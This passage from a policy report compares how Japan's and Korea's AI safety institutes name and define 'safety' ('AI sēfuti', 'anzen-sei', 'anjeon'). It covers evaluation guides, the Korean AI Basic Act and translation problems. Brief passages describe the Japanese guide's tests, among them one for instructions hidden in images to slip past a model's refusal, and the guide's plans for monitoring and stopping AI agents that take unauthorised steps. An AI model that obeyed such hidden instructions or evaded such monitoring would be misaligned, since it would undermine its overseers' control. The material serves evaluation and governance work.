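| Privacy protection | *puraibashī hogo* (プライバシー保護) | Respect privacy and obey the relevant laws | 1 |
| Security | *sekyuriti kakuho* (セキュリティ確保) | Stop tampering from changing or halting a system | 1 |
| Transparency | *tōmei-sei* (透明性) | Keep systems verifiable and give reasonable information | 6 |

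*Anzen-sei* is therefore only one of the six elements of *AI sēfuti*, as the institute reminds readers in a note. The meaning of *anzen-sei* here is close to the engineering one. The harms in the table are nearly those of Guide 51, the international standard on safety, with harm to the mind stated separately. Half of the ten perspectives, including privacy and explainability, have no link to *anzen-sei*.

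### The reason the institute gave for the loanword

Nakazato Katsuhisa (中里克久), a Fujitsu researcher on loan to the institute, helped write and edit the guide. In a January 2025 talk, *生成AI/基盤モデルの利活用とAIセーフティの動向について*, he explained that the institute mainly says *AI sēfuti*, even in Japanese, because the term is slightly broader than *anzen-sei* in its conventional sense. It covers the engineering idea of safety and also a state in which users can trust AI. He used the English word "trustworthiness" for this, to distinguish it from "reliability" in the engineer's sense.

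He gave two definitions from Japan's industrial standards alongside this explanation. One is the Guide 51 definition of *anzen*. The other defines *anzen-sei* as a system's ability to maintain *anzen*, where the system consists of the source of the risk and whoever is exposed to it. Neither definition includes fair treatment or explaining decisions.

In one of Nakazato's examples, a company trained a recruitment system on its past hiring decisions. The people who made those decisions had favoured men, so the system learned to treat women unfairly. An engineer could reasonably call the system safe because it injures nobody and breaks nothing, but it doesn't meet the guide's broader standard of *AI sēfuti*, which includes fairness.

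Japanese engineers already had a fixed definition of *anzen*, and stretching it to cover discrimination and transparency would have confused them, which is a good reason to want a second word. *Sēfuti* was less tied to an existing definition, so the institute could define it as it liked. Readers who knew the English term would also have expected a broad meaning, because "AI safety" already covered much more than accidents.

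Nakazato's explanation is weaker evidence about the institute's name. He was speaking eleven months after the founding about a term that he and his colleagues used in their guides, and he didn't attribute the reason to the officials who named the institute. Kishida's usage is also evidence against that reason, because he described the institute's subject as *anzen-sei* both in December 2023 and in Seoul, with no sign that he meant *sēfuti* to be broader. The documents fit a simpler order of events, in which the institute inherited a katakana name and its staff then found a use for the loanword.

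"Slightly broader" is also an understatement. The conventional sense of *anzen-sei* accounts for one element in six.

### What disappears in English

The institute also publishes the guide in English, with a line on the cover that refers readers to the original for accuracy. The line is needed because English uses "safety" for both *sēfuti* and *anzen-sei*. In the English text of March 2025, "AI Safety" is a state that includes "safety and fairness", and the note about *anzen-sei* is translated as a reminder that "safety" is "one of the elements encompassed in AI Safety". English readers have only the letters "AI" and a capital S to distinguish two terms that are separate words in different scripts in Japanese. The translators also capitalized inconsistently, writing both "AI Safety evaluation" and "AI safety evaluation".

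The institute's other English publications have the same problem. Japan's 2024 innovation strategy has a heading about ensuring the *anzen* and *anshin* of AI, and one item under it is the study of AI's *anzen-sei*. In its English *Overview of the Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI)* (2025), the institute translated the heading as "Ensuring AI Safety" and the item as "Consideration of AI safety", so the item looks like a repetition of the heading.

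| Japanese | Meaning in context | The institute's English |
|---|---|---|
| *AI sēfuti* | all six elements together | AI Safety, AI safety |
| *anzen-sei* | one of the six elements | safety |
| *AI no anzen-sei* | the *anzen-sei* of AI, as a policy subject | AI safety |
| *AI no anzen anshin* | safety of AI and people's peace of mind about it | AI Safety |
| *anzen anshin*, in the guide | safety and peace of mind | safety and security |
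| *sekyuriti* | protection against attack and tampering | security |

The last two rows show a second confusion. The translators rendered *anshin*, which is unrelated to hacking, as "security", the word they also needed for *sekyuriti*. The choice is understandable because they were following the stock phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy", but a foreign reader could mistake a sentence about public confidence for one about cyberattacks. The English summary also replaces "trustworthy" with "reliable", the word Nakazato had warned against.

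The guide is still usable in English. Its tests are concrete, and a developer who works through them will check for bias and data leaks whatever the heading is. The loss matters more in short texts, such as slides and speeches, where an English reader can't tell whether "AI safety" is a defined term, a general subject or a government slogan.

### How the guide changed between 2024 and 2026

The definition of *AI sēfuti* is worded the same in versions 1.01, 1.10 and 1.20, except for the edition of the business guidelines it cites. The six elements and the note about *anzen-sei* are also the same. The versions differ in which systems the institute wants companies to evaluate and which effects it wants them to consider.

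The 2024 guide covered systems built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. It limited evaluation to effects a system might have directly on its users, such as a discriminatory answer or an abusive one that causes distress. The institute postponed covering models that handle pictures as well as text.

In version 1.10, released on 28 March 2025, the institute kept the same ten perspectives but added test questions about images under several of them. A picture and a caption can each be harmless but become harmful together, so evaluators should check whether the system handles such combinations safely. They should also ask it to draw people in a given occupation and look for bias in sex, age or race, and show it a photograph of a face to see whether it refuses to give the person's name and address. Another test checks whether an attacker can get instructions past the system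 by hiding them in an image when it would reject the same instructions as text.

The institute made a larger change in version 1.20, dated 7 July 2026, which added two perspectives for AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks with some independence and can act on other computer systems. One perspective covers autonomous behaviour and the other covers interaction with the outside environment. Both depend on what the guide calls observation and control. Observation means monitoring an agent continuously to detect problems, such as steps it has no authority to take, and control means having a way to stop or correct it.

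Evaluators now have to consider a system's effects on the networks, databases and outside services it can reach, as well as on its users. For agents, they should also consider indirect effects where appropriate. The risks in the new edition include agents that reinforce each other's biases, trade on false information without human involvement, or leave people lonelier and dependent on them. One suggested test checks whether a person can intervene when an agent takes on a high-risk task, such as signing contracts or publishing material meant to sway public opinion.

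The expanded table in version 1.20 links autonomous behaviour to human-centredness, *sekyuriti* and transparency, but not to *anzen-sei*. The institute explains that it marked only direct links for the agent perspectives, so it wasn't denying that a runaway agent can hurt people. But a reader who took *AI sēfuti* to mean the same as *anzen-sei* would probably have expected that link before any other.

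All three versions of the guide contain little about wider harm to society. The institute accepts that such harm matters, but says experts in Japan and abroad are still debating how to evaluate it. It published a separate survey of AI's effects on society in October 2025, according to its second annual report, *AIセーフティ年次レポート 2025* (2026). *AI sēfuti* therefore covers many kinds of harm, but the guide's tests have mostly concerned harm to the person using the system.

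### The activity map

In February 2025 the institute tried to map the whole field of AI safety in an English discussion paper, *Activity Map on AI Safety* (AMAIS). The paper sets out 15 activities needed to achieve AI safety, ranging from red-teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses) and data quality to education and equal access. The institute drew them from documents of the Hiroshima process and the Seoul summit, and arranged them under three goals: safety, inclusivity and innovation.

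As in the guide, "safety" is one part of "AI safety", but the other parts are different. One of the map's three goals is innovation, which the institute had left out of its six elements five months earlier. This probably reflects the map's sources more than a change of mind, since the leaders in Seoul had adopted a declaration on "safe, innovative and inclusive AI". The institute presents the map as material for discussion and says it doesn't prescribe activities for anyone.

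The paper ends with four problems of terminology that the institute ran into while making the map:

1. Some terms have vague definitions or none, such as "AI agent".
2. Some have several overlapping meanings. "Red teaming" means one thing in cybersecurity and another in AI safety.
3. Some ideas have several names.
4. Some terms look alike but differ, such as "misinformation" and "disinformation".

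"Safety" fits the second problem well, because the map uses it both for the whole field and for one of the field's three goals. However, the word is not among the examples.

### How the word compares with the mandate

The institute's official work is broad enough to need a word with a broad meaning. In its overview slides of 1 July 2026, AISI Japan keeps its three roles of government support, national hub and international work, but now speaks of leading international coordination as well as cooperating. A year earlier, it had listed work with research institutes as the third role and put foreign partners under the hub. Both sets of slides name five areas the institute may deal with: effects on society, governance, AI systems, content and data. It adjusts its scope within these areas to developments in Japan and abroad.

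The institute's membership also grew, from ten ministries and agencies at the start to twelve by April 2025. The original ten included the defence ministry, the police and the National Security Secretariat. The health, agriculture and transport ministries then joined, but the total rose by only two because the institute now counts two offices of the Cabinet Secretariat as one. Five research and technology agencies, including IPA, also take part.

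The definition of *AI sēfuti* fits some of these members better than others. *Anzen-sei* and privacy can cover a health ministry's concerns, and *sekyuriti* can cover those of a cybersecurity office. None of the six elements covers military use or the defence of the state. The closest item in the guide is a test of whether a system will give out information useful for terrorism or for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The institute says in both annual reports that the scope of *AI sēfuti* has expanded to include national security (*anzen hoshō*) in the United States, but it presents this as one country's situation, not as part of its own definition.

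That may be changing. On 21 May 2026, in opening remarks titled *主催者挨拶*, Murakami reported that the institute was reviewing its mission after two years and planned to grow from 30 staff to about 60. She listed three proposed contributions: spreading trustworthy AI products, helping Japan to lead on international standards, and helping on the technical side to prevent events that threaten the *anzen* of the state, including harm to people's lives and property. For the third, the institute used plain *anzen*, the older and wider word, rather than *sēfuti* or *anzen hoshō*.

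### Everyday usage is looser than the definition

The institute often departs from a strict reading of the guide, in which *anzen-sei* means one element and *AI sēfuti* means the whole. In the July 2026 overview, it calls itself the central body in Japan for the *anzen-sei* of AI. Taken literally, this would put it in charge of only one of the six elements, which can't be the intended meaning. The institute attributes the phrase to the government's 2024 innovation strategy, which came out before the guide, and had already quoted it in the June 2025 slides.

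Other examples come from the institute's own staff:

- The 2025 slides describe the evaluation guide as a set of basic ideas for evaluating the *anzen-sei* of AI systems, although the guide is about *AI sēfuti* and warns readers that the two differ.
- A slide on AMAIS, in both years, has *AI sēfuti* in its heading and *AI no anzen-sei* in the title it gives for the same map.
- The agreement between the institute and its five partner agencies has *AI sēfuti insutityūto* in its title, but its articles are about joint research on *AI anzen-sei*.
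- By July 2026 the secretariat had three groups, and one of them was the *Anzen Kenshō Gurūpu*, or "safety verification group".

The annual reports vary in the same way. In the first, from February 2025, the institute promises better evaluation methods for *AI sēfuti*. In the second, from March 2026, it reprints the definition of *AI sēfuti* on the opening page and then announces plans to create measures of *AI anzen-sei*. These two headings are weak evidence of a return to the established word, since the 2025 slides mix the terms just as freely.

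The institute's benchmark project gives the clearest sign that *AI sēfuti* has not become the obvious Japanese word for the field. Sekine Satoshi (関根, 2025), a language-technology researcher who was one of the institute's deputy directors by July 2026, presented the project in October 2025 as *生成AIの安全性ベンチマークをAll Japan/One Teamで構築するプロジェクト*, which uses *anzen-sei* for "safety". But he described the project's scope in English as "Safety & Security", invited the audience to suggest a suitable Japanese term, and used "S&S" in the meantime. *AI sēfuti* would fit as the guide defines it, because that definition includes *sekyuriti*. His draft categories also begin with bias, discrimination and hate speech under *anzen-sei*, whereas the guide treats discrimination mainly as a matter of fairness.

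By May 2026 the project's Japanese title contained both *anzen-sei*, the established word for safety, and *sekyuritī*, a loanword for security. At the event where she announced the mission review, Murakami explained the project's purpose using the words *anzen* and *anshin*. She took her definition of *anzen* from Guide 51 and her definition of *anshin* from a general dictionary. She argued that people need technical means for *anzen* and good information for *anshin*. She used *sēfuti* in the institute's name and the titles of its publications, but not to explain what the public should gain.

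In speech, people can avoid choosing between *anzen* and *sēfuti* by using the abbreviation "AISI", which is read *eishī* and includes neither word. The institute was still printing that reading beside "AISI" on slides in May 2026, two years after it first asked people to say it that way.

### The British summit in the founding story

The institute has also changed how it describes its founding. In a heading in its June 2025 slides, it wrote that Japan "too" established an institute, after the discussions in the Hiroshima process and at the *AI sēfuti samitto* in Britain. In the July 2026 heading, it kept the Hiroshima process but dropped the summit and the word "too". Britain launched its own institute at the summit, so the new version makes the Japanese one look more like a domestic initiative.

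The slides aren't enough to connect this change with the British and American governments' retreat from the word "safety". The timeline under the new heading omits the summit, but it also omits Kishida's announcement of December 2023, and the institute surely wasn't disowning him. It lists later stages of the Hiroshima process instead, up to March 2025. *Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI)* (2025), an English version from August 2025 that comes between the two, already omits November 2023 from its timeline but still names the "UK-hosted AI Safety Summit" in its heading. Someone may have needed room for newer events and then shortened the heading to match. The July 2026 slide still links to the British government's page on the summit in a footnote.

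## How Korea chose anjeon and wrote it into law, 2024 to 2026

South Korea announced its own institute at the Seoul summit of 21 May 2024, which it hosted jointly with Britain. Britain, the United States and Japan already had institutes, and Canada had budgeted for one. Within two days the science minister, Lee Jong-ho, said the Korean institute would open at ETRI, a large state-funded research institute for electronics and telecommunications. In Daum's *Korea to establish AI safety institute at ETRI* (2024), he talks about public anxiety over the risks of AI and the need to tell good uses of language models from bad ones, but he does not discuss the name.

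In late September the government promised to open the institute by the end of November, according to MLex's *South Korea to set up AI safety institute by November* (2024). The opening ceremony took place on 27 November in Pangyo, a technology district south of Seoul. The Korea Times' *Korea's AI safety institute officially launches* (2024) reports that the science ministry described the institute's aim as responding to the various risks of a fast-moving technology. There is no known ministry statement about the choice of name. This is less puzzling than the same gap in Japan, because *anjeon* is the word a Korean translator would use for "safety".

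### The Korean text of the Seoul Declaration

The leaders in Seoul adopted a declaration and a statement of intent on the science of AI safety, both of which encourage governments to set up AI safety institutes. *Global AI Safety Institutes* (유, 노 and colleagues, 2024) reprints the Korean text and credits it to South Korea's presidential office. The text uses *AI anjeon yeonguso* (AI안전연구소) for such institutes in any country. Fourteen companies also pledged in Seoul to, among other things, act on feedback from an *AI anjeon yeonguso*. South Korea did not have one until six months later.

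The translators used *anjeon* for "safe", *boanseong* for "secure" and *silloeseong* (신뢰성) for "trustworthy" in the phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy". Later in the declaration, they translated "research security" as *yeongu boan*. A Korean reader can therefore tell which English word each term translates. Japanese officials had turned the same phrase into *anshin*, *anzen* and trustworthy, a slogan that doesn't let readers work out the original English wording.

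In the same text, the British summit of 2023 is the *AI anjeonseong jeongsang hoeui* (AI 안전성 정상회의), with the abstract noun, while the institutes have plain *anjeon*. Japanese officials had also named the summit and the institutes differently, but they switched from an established word to katakana, while the Koreans only dropped the suffix *-seong*.

### A generic term before it was a name

유 and colleagues at the Software Policy and Research Institute (SPRI), a government-backed body, wrote their report to help work out what the Korean institute should do. They first published it on 23 July 2024, four months before the institute opened. They use the term *AI anjeon yeonguso* for the British, American and Japanese institutes, the ones planned in Canada and South Korea, and a national institute that a scientist had proposed in India.

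They had read the Japanese government's documents, and in one footnote they list the Tokyo institute as an author under its Korean name, *AI anjeon yeonguso*, next to a document title that contains *AI sēfuti insutityūto* in katakana. They didn't write the loanword in hangul or comment on it. They evidently saw it as the Japanese name for a kind of institute that already had a Korean one.

*Yeonguso* was just as ordinary a choice for "institute". 유 and colleagues use it for America's National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Alan Turing Institute in London and even Britain's National Physical Laboratory. SPRI's own Korean name also ends in *yeonguso*. The main alternative was *yeonguwon* (연구원), the last word in ETRI's name, and *yeonguso* seems a natural enough name for a unit inside a *yeonguwon*.

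In Korean writing about AI, *anjeon* already covered much more than accidents five years before the British summit. In *Safety Issues of Artificial Intelligence and Policy Responses*, Yang (2018) wrote *anjeonseong* with "Safety" in brackets after it, and sorted the problems into four groups: opaque development, development without regard to ethics, malfunctions for which nobody is clearly responsible, and invasions of privacy. A traditional engineer would count only the malfunctions as a safety problem.

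The name appears to be a default translation. Officials took a term that Korean writers already used for the foreign institutes and replaced the letters "AI" with *ingong jineung*. 노 and 조, who helped write the SPRI report, later moved to Korea AISI, so at least two people connect the generic term with the institute. They didn't necessarily choose the name, since the presidential office was using the same words in May.

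If officials considered an alternative, it was probably *silloeseong*, "trustworthiness", rather than the loanword *seipeuti*. Korean AI policy had leaned towards ethics and trust. The science ministry's ethical standards of December 2020 listed *anjeonseong* as one of ten requirements, and the telecommunications standards association published requirements for trustworthy AI systems in December 2023. The name "AI trustworthiness institute" would have suited this earlier work, but it would have been a poor match for the institutes in London and Washington, and joining them was partly the aim of the plan announced in Seoul. The Korean government seems to have copied the foreign title as faithfully as the Japanese government did, by translating it.

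### Did language policy decide it?

Korean rules on official language favour a word like *anjeon*. Under the Framework Act on Korean Language, in force since 2005, public bodies must write official documents in hangul and in terms the general public can easily understand. The National Institute of Korean Language also proposes replacements for foreign words, as its Japanese counterpart did for *sekyuriti*. No document links these rules to the naming of the AI institute, so their influence is an inference.

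The rule about script would not have kept *seipeuti* out, because 세이프티 is written in hangul. The rule about easy terms is more of an obstacle, since every Korean knows *anjeon* and a civil servant would have had to defend writing anything else. But official names sometimes include loanwords. The Korean name of the Presidential Committee on the Digital Platform Government uses loanwords for both "digital" and "platform". The AI Basic Act, which gives the institute its legal basis, provides for an *ingong jineung jeongchaek senteo* (AI policy centre) in the article just before the institute's, and *senteo* is the English word "centre". Lee, writing on food law, had likewise found that the drafting rules left room for *riseukeu* ("risk").

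Yang's article is better evidence against policy having played a large role. The rules on official documents don't apply to a scholar writing in an engineering journal, and Yang still chose *anjeonseong*. Koreans outside government were using the word because it was already the normal one.

Language policy may explain the first part of the name better than the second. Researchers and newspapers often write *AI anjeon yeonguso*, with "AI" in Latin letters, while the official name spells out *ingong jineung*, as do the names of the other bodies in the AI Basic Act. A preference for hangul in official texts would explain this difference. For *anjeon*, the rules at most discouraged borrowing the English word "safety", as Tokyo had done.

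### What the institute's staff took anjeon to mean

After 노 and 조 joined Korea AISI, they and 유 tried to settle what *anjeon* covered in *Definition and Scope of AI Safety*. They complained that people used AI *anjeon* interchangeably with trustworthiness, ethics, accountability, robustness and *boan*, and that there was no agreed definition. They wanted one so that ministries could avoid duplicating existing policies and find the gaps between them. They worked mainly from international standards and from definitions by the EU, the OECD and American standards officials.

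유 and colleagues begin with the dictionary definition of *anjeon*, which is either a state without danger or a mind at ease and a body unharmed. Each industry narrows the meaning to fit its own hazards, as in railway *anjeon*, nuclear *anjeon* or food *anjeon*. SPRI had already divided software *anjeon* into a narrow sense, preventing accidents caused by software errors, and a broad one, being well prepared for anything that could hurt people. 유 and colleagues divide AI *anjeon* in the same way.

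In the narrow sense, AI *anjeon* is a technical standard. Developers remove hazards and add safeguards so that a system does no harm, and they need to secure fairness, explainability, robustness and transparency. In the broad sense, it means being sufficiently prepared, technically and institutionally, for an AI system's hazards and for the side effects and damage that follow its release. The broad sense also includes the accountability of companies. The paper describes international discussion as having moved towards the broad sense, and it recommends outside certification and insurance alongside technical work.

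| Term | Korean | Meaning given by 유 and colleagues | Relation to AI *anjeon* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | *silloeseong* (신뢰성) | Meeting people's expectations in a way that someone can verify | The widest idea, of which *anjeon* is a core requirement |
| Ethics | *yulli* (윤리) | Norms for building AI in line with rights, moral values and the common good | A guide to trustworthiness, separate from *anjeon* |
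| Accountability | *chaengmuseong* (책무성) | A company's duty to answer for failures and harm | Part of the broad sense only |
| Robustness | *gyeongoseong* (견고성) | Keeping up performance under any circumstances | Part of the narrow sense |
| Reliability | *anjeongseong* (안정성) | Consistently behaving as intended | Grouped with robustness |
| Security | *boanseong* (보안성) | Protecting information and limiting access to it | Defined, but absent from the authors' diagram |

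"Reliability" is especially easy to confuse with "safety" in Korean because one translation of it, *anjeongseong* (안정성, literally "stability"), differs from *anjeonseong* (안전성, "safety") by one consonant. According to the paper, other writers translate "reliability" with the words for robustness or trustworthiness, so the English term can appear in Korean as three different words.

유 and colleagues list *boan* among the terms that people confuse with AI *anjeon*, and their summary of a standard on trustworthiness lists it as a separate property alongside *anjeonseong*. But their diagram of how the terms relate leaves *boan* out, so defence against attackers falls under reliability, which they describe as including a system's response to outside attacks. This helps to explain why they put protecting models from cyberattack under *anjeon* in the narrow sense, since a system that stops working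 properly when attacked has a robustness problem, whoever caused it.

Nakazato, of the Japanese institute, had defended *sēfuti* as broader than *anzen-sei*. 유 and colleagues start from the same international definition of safety but include fairness and transparency in *anjeon*, even in what they call its narrow sense, without needing a loanword. This makes the term less precise, because the definition they quote concerns danger to life, health, property and the environment, and gives no reason to call an unfair system unsafe.

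*AI 안전을 위한 규제와 거버넌스* (김윤명, 2024), a law article on regulation for AI *anjeon*, takes a similarly broad view for different reasons. It treats AI *anjeon* as the policy goal of guaranteeing the people's *anjeon* against harm from developing or using AI, and counts transparency and fairness among the ways to reach it. This makes fairness a means to safety, which is easier to defend than making it a component of safety. The article also proposes liability without fault and a reversed burden of proof.

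### The definition in the AI Basic Act

The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, a month after the institute opened. The act became law on 21 January 2025 and took effect on 22 January 2026, according to *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The government promulgated an amendment on 20 January 2026. Article 12 is headed "AI Safety Institute" in the official English list of the amended act's articles (Ministry of Science and ICT, 2026). Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* notes that the institute already existed, so Article 12 gave it and its name a legal basis.

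Article 12 concerns an institute under the science minister that is responsible for securing AI *anjeon*. CoinGeek's *South Korea AI Act comes into force with safety measures* (2026) quotes the definition in English as protecting people's lives, bodies and property from risks associated with AI, and maintaining a foundation of trust in a society that uses AI. CoinGeek is a cryptocurrency news site, but official summaries support the first part of the definition. The Ministry of Science and ICT (2024) also listed lives, bodies and property on the day the act passed, as does the OECD in its entry on the law.

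Korean laws often mention life, body and property together. The Framework Act on the Management of Disasters and Safety, which deals with floods, fires and collapsed buildings, also aims to protect all three, and its Korean title contains *anjeon*. The wording in Article 12 is probably a stock phrase, and it added AI to the dangers from which the state already promises to keep people safe.

This kind of definition depends on who is harmed, whatever the cause. A faulty medical system and a terrorist using a chatbot both threaten lives, so both fall under AI *anjeon*, and lawmakers did not need *boan* to cover the terrorist. Including property widens the scope considerably, because the definition then also covers a criminal who clones a relative's voice to cheat someone out of money, even though no one is physically hurt.

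Other problems fit the definition badly. If a spy copies the weights of a Korean company's model, the company loses valuable property, but the danger to everyone else depends on what the spy does next. Military secrets fit even worse, because the first half of the definition is about protecting people and their property rather than the state.

Unfairness is the hardest harm to fit into the act's definition of AI *anjeon*. That definition covers property, but Nakazato's recruitment system, which is biased against women, takes no property from anyone unless a lost job counts. 유 and colleagues would call the bias a failure of *anjeon* in the narrow sense. Under the act, the system more obviously belongs to "high-impact AI", which covers systems that can seriously affect life, physical safety or fundamental rights. CSET's translation lists hiring among the high-impact areas, as well as loans,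 student assessment, police use of fingerprints and faces, nuclear plants and drinking water.

The second half of the definition, on maintaining a foundation of trust, could close this gap. An official could argue that people will stop trusting AI if they see it discriminate against women in hiring, so work on discrimination helps maintain that trust. But the same argument could justify work on almost anything people dislike about AI, which makes the statutory meaning of *anjeon* much less definite than the list of life, body and property suggests.

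Trust is also a broader idea than safety in the act as a whole. The law's title includes "trust," and Article 32, the duty to ensure AI safety, is in a chapter on ethics and trustworthiness. This is close to the ranking that 유 and colleagues propose. When the act took effect, Kim Kyeong-man, the deputy minister responsible for AI policy, told reporters that the goal was for people to use AI with a sense of trust. Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* describes the institute's job as assessing both safety and trust.

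Unlike the engineers' definition, the statutory one, as CoinGeek quotes it, does not include a tolerable level of risk. Lee had warned that ordinary Koreans take *anjeon* to mean the absence of all danger, and nothing in the quoted wording rules out that reading. In practice, the institute has to decide how much risk is too much when it designs its tests.

ITIF, an American think tank on technology policy, summarises the institute's tasks under Article 12 as analysing risks, developing criteria and techniques for evaluating safety, and cooperating internationally. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) criticises Article 32 for basing safety duties on the amount of computing power used to train a system, which ITIF considers a poor guide to danger. ITIF would drop the computing-power threshold and amend Article 12 so that the institute could evaluate systems already in use.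 It wants the institute to test models in high-impact fields, track failures and publish the results.

ITIF generally favours light regulation, but its objection exposes a mismatch between the two articles. The institute's purpose under Article 12 depends on harm to people, while a company's duty under Article 32 depends on how much computing power was used to train the model. A small model that gives fatal medical advice is therefore a matter of AI *anjeon* under Article 12 but does not trigger the duty under Article 32. Computing power does have an advantage as a trigger, since a company can measure it before anyone has been hurt.

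Nobody has had much chance to test the limits of the statutory meaning. The government promised a grace period of at least a year from January 2026, during which it would advise companies rather than investigate or penalise them.

### The bodies responsible for boan and anbo

South Korea already had organisations for most of the work that English speakers call "security". Their Korean names use *boan*, which means protection against intrusion and leaks, or *anbo*, which means national security.

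| Body | Korean name | Word in the name | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Security Research Institute, attached to ETRI | 국가보안기술연구소 (*Gukga Boan Gisul Yeonguso*) | *boan* | Cryptography and the protection of state networks |
| Financial Security Institute | 금융보안원 (*Geumyung Boanwon*) | *boan* | Protecting banks and other financial firms from intruders |
| Korea Internet & Security Agency | 한국인터넷진흥원 (*Hanguk Inteonet Jinheungwon*) | neither | Hacking of private companies, among other internet matters |
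| Office of National Security | 국가안보실 (*Gukga Anbosil*) | *anbo* | Advising the president on defence and foreign threats |
| Ministry of the Interior and Safety | 행정안전부 (*Haengjeong Anjeonbu*) | *anjeon* | Disasters and local government |
| AI Safety Institute, within ETRI | 인공지능안전연구소 (*Ingong Jineung Anjeon Yeonguso*) | *anjeon* | Risks of AI |

The National Security Research Institute matters most for the AI institute's name. Its Korean name means "national *boan* technology research institute", though its English name suggests a centre for the study of foreign policy. Like the AI institute, it is a *yeonguso* and belongs to ETRI. An *AI boan yeonguso* at ETRI would have sounded like an offshoot of the National Security Research Institute, and *anjeon* avoided that confusion. There is no sign that anyone chose *anjeon* for this purpose, but it would have been a reason not to look for another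 word.

The presidential office set up a separate forum for AI in March 2025. According to the Office of the President of the Republic of Korea's *「National AI Security Consultative Group」 Launched* (2025), the Office of National Security convened officials from seven agencies, including the defence, foreign and science ministries, and made the National Intelligence Service the secretariat. The announcement is in English, and "security" could translate either *boan* or *anbo*. *Anbo* is more likely, because the group was to assess the risks of AI from the standpoint of national security.

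The institute is not listed as a participant, but the group planned a working party of public institutions with AI expertise, which could well include it. Wang Yunjong, the deputy national security adviser, warned the officials about the misuse of AI and the loss of control over AI systems. The institute's staff would have been familiar with both risks, which 유 and colleagues list under AI *anjeon*. Korean has separate words for safety and national security, but the dangers discussed under each overlap.

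*Boan* overlaps with *anjeon* in the same way, even within ETRI. Three weeks after the AI institute opened there, two other ETRI researchers, 진 and 김 (2024), described deepfake sex crimes and AI phishing as new *boan* threats and argued that existing *boan* systems would struggle to deal with them. 유 and colleagues count similar crimes under AI *anjeon* in the broad sense. Both terms are reasonable, because cybersecurity specialists see an attacker using a new tool, while AI specialists see an AI system being misused.

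### National security work inside the institute

Korea AISI has taken on some of this security work itself. Its three research sections cover policy and international collaboration, evaluation frameworks, and basic research. The institute's *Organization* lists responding to AI risks in national security among the policy section's tasks. According to the institute's *AI Safety Policy*, the staff collect information about AI risks from a national security perspective, look for weaknesses that AI creates in national infrastructure, and work out countermeasures.

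Infrastructure fits the statutory definition well enough, since people die when power and water fail. The policy section also assesses the effects of AI on the economy, employment and the environment, does research on ethics and AI literacy, and advises companies on foreign regulations. Hardly any of this work directly concerns life, body or property, so its inclusion depends on the clause about trust or on a broad idea of what *anjeon* involves.

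The policy section also supported a "safety and trust" subcommittee of the National AI Committee, the president's advisory body. The government enlarged and renamed that committee in September 2025. None of the eight subcommittees that ITIF then listed had safety in its name, though one was for defence and security. Another subcommittee, such as the one on society, may have taken over the work.

Korea AI Safety Institute's *AISI Leadership* describes the institute's first director, Kim Myuhng-joo, as a security expert with a background in computer science and more than 30 years in security and digital ethics. From 2019 he ran a research centre called Right AI with Security & Ethics. He also wrote or promoted the "Seoul PACT", an early Korean declaration on AI ethics whose initials stand for publicness, accountability, controllability and transparency. He contributed to the AI Basic Act, though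 the institute doesn't specify which parts.

His career would also have suited the head of an *AI boan yeonguso*, so his appointment suggests that the ministry did not take *anjeon* to exclude security. The appointment is weaker evidence about the name, because the government had been calling the planned body an *AI anjeon yeonguso* since May.

By October 2026 the institute was testing for dangers that have their own words in Korean. *AI도 '스트레스 테스트' 한다* (정, 2026), a newspaper report from a visit to its offices, describes staff testing the latest Korean and foreign models for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity (*saibeo boan*), national security (*gukga anbo*) and autonomous behaviour by agents. The headline calls the institute a testing ground for AI *anjeon*. The article is part of a series called *AI seipeugadeu*, the English word "safeguard" spelled in hangul. Korean journalists, at least,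 were willing to borrow from English for a title, but they kept *anjeon* for the subject and the institute.

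## How governments and analysts abroad read the two names

Most foreign officials encounter the two institutes under their English names, which differ in little except the country. In her slides of May 2026, Murakami gave the Japanese institute's official names as *AI sēfuti insutityūto* and "Japan AI Safety Institute", or J-AISI. Korea AISI's introductory web page, *Creating a Better Future with Safe and Trustworthy AI*, uses "Korea Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute (Korea AISI)". Both institutes added the country in English, since it does not appear in the Japanese or Korean name.

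Governments and analysts abroad mostly add a country label to the abbreviation "AISI". American officials wrote "ROK AISI", with "ROK" standing for "Republic of Korea", and J-AISI refers to its Singaporean counterpart as "SG-AISI". In their 2024 Korean report, 유 and colleagues used "JPAISI" for the institute in Tokyo.

English readers may also mistake a new translation for a new policy. Hiramoto, now one of Japan AISI's deputy directors, translated the heading on *anzen* and *anshin* (peace of mind) in Japan's 2024 innovation strategy as "Realize the AI Safety" in *AI safety initiative in Japan* (2024). The institute translated it as "Ensuring AI Safety" in 2025 and changed this to "Ensuring AI safety and security" in July 2026. The strategy is the same one, and "security" is only the translators' usual word for *anshin*, but a reader who knew that Britain had renamed its institute in 2025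 might think Japan was following.

Japan AISI's *Hiroshima Global Forum for Trustworthy AI 開催のお知らせ*, a bilingual notice for a conference in January 2026, uses "security" in its usual sense. It calls the institute's counterparts abroad "AI safety and security agencies", and the Japanese text uses *anzen-sei* for "safety" and *sekyuriti* for "security". An English reader can't tell that this "security" has a different meaning from the one in the strategy's heading.

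The organisers of a July 2026 conference in Seoul also added "security" to their English title. 방 (2026), in *로봇탑재 피지컬AI 해킹"...에임인텔리전스, 8일 행사 개최*, gives the English title as "Seoul Forum on AI Safety & Security", while the Korean title mentions only *anjeon* ("safety"). Korean has a word for security, *boan*, but the organisers evidently felt the Korean title didn't need it.

### The Seoul texts in three languages

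Ten countries and the European Union agreed at the Seoul summit on 21 May 2024 to develop a network of institutes. In the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), their leaders commended work on "public and/or government-backed institutions, including AI Safety Institutes". The declaration they adopted with it supports "AI safety institutes, research programmes and/or other relevant institutions", in the English text published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The summit announcement, preserved in India Education Diary's *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes*, described the future members as "similar to the UK's AI Safety Institute" and included Japan's institute among them. None of this wording required members to have "safety" in their names.

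Japan's foreign ministry published a provisional translation of the Seoul Declaration, *安全、革新的で包摂的なＡＩのためのソウル宣言* (2024). Comparing it with the Korean text that 유 and colleagues reprint shows how differently the two governments translated the same English.

| English | Japanese translation | Korean translation |
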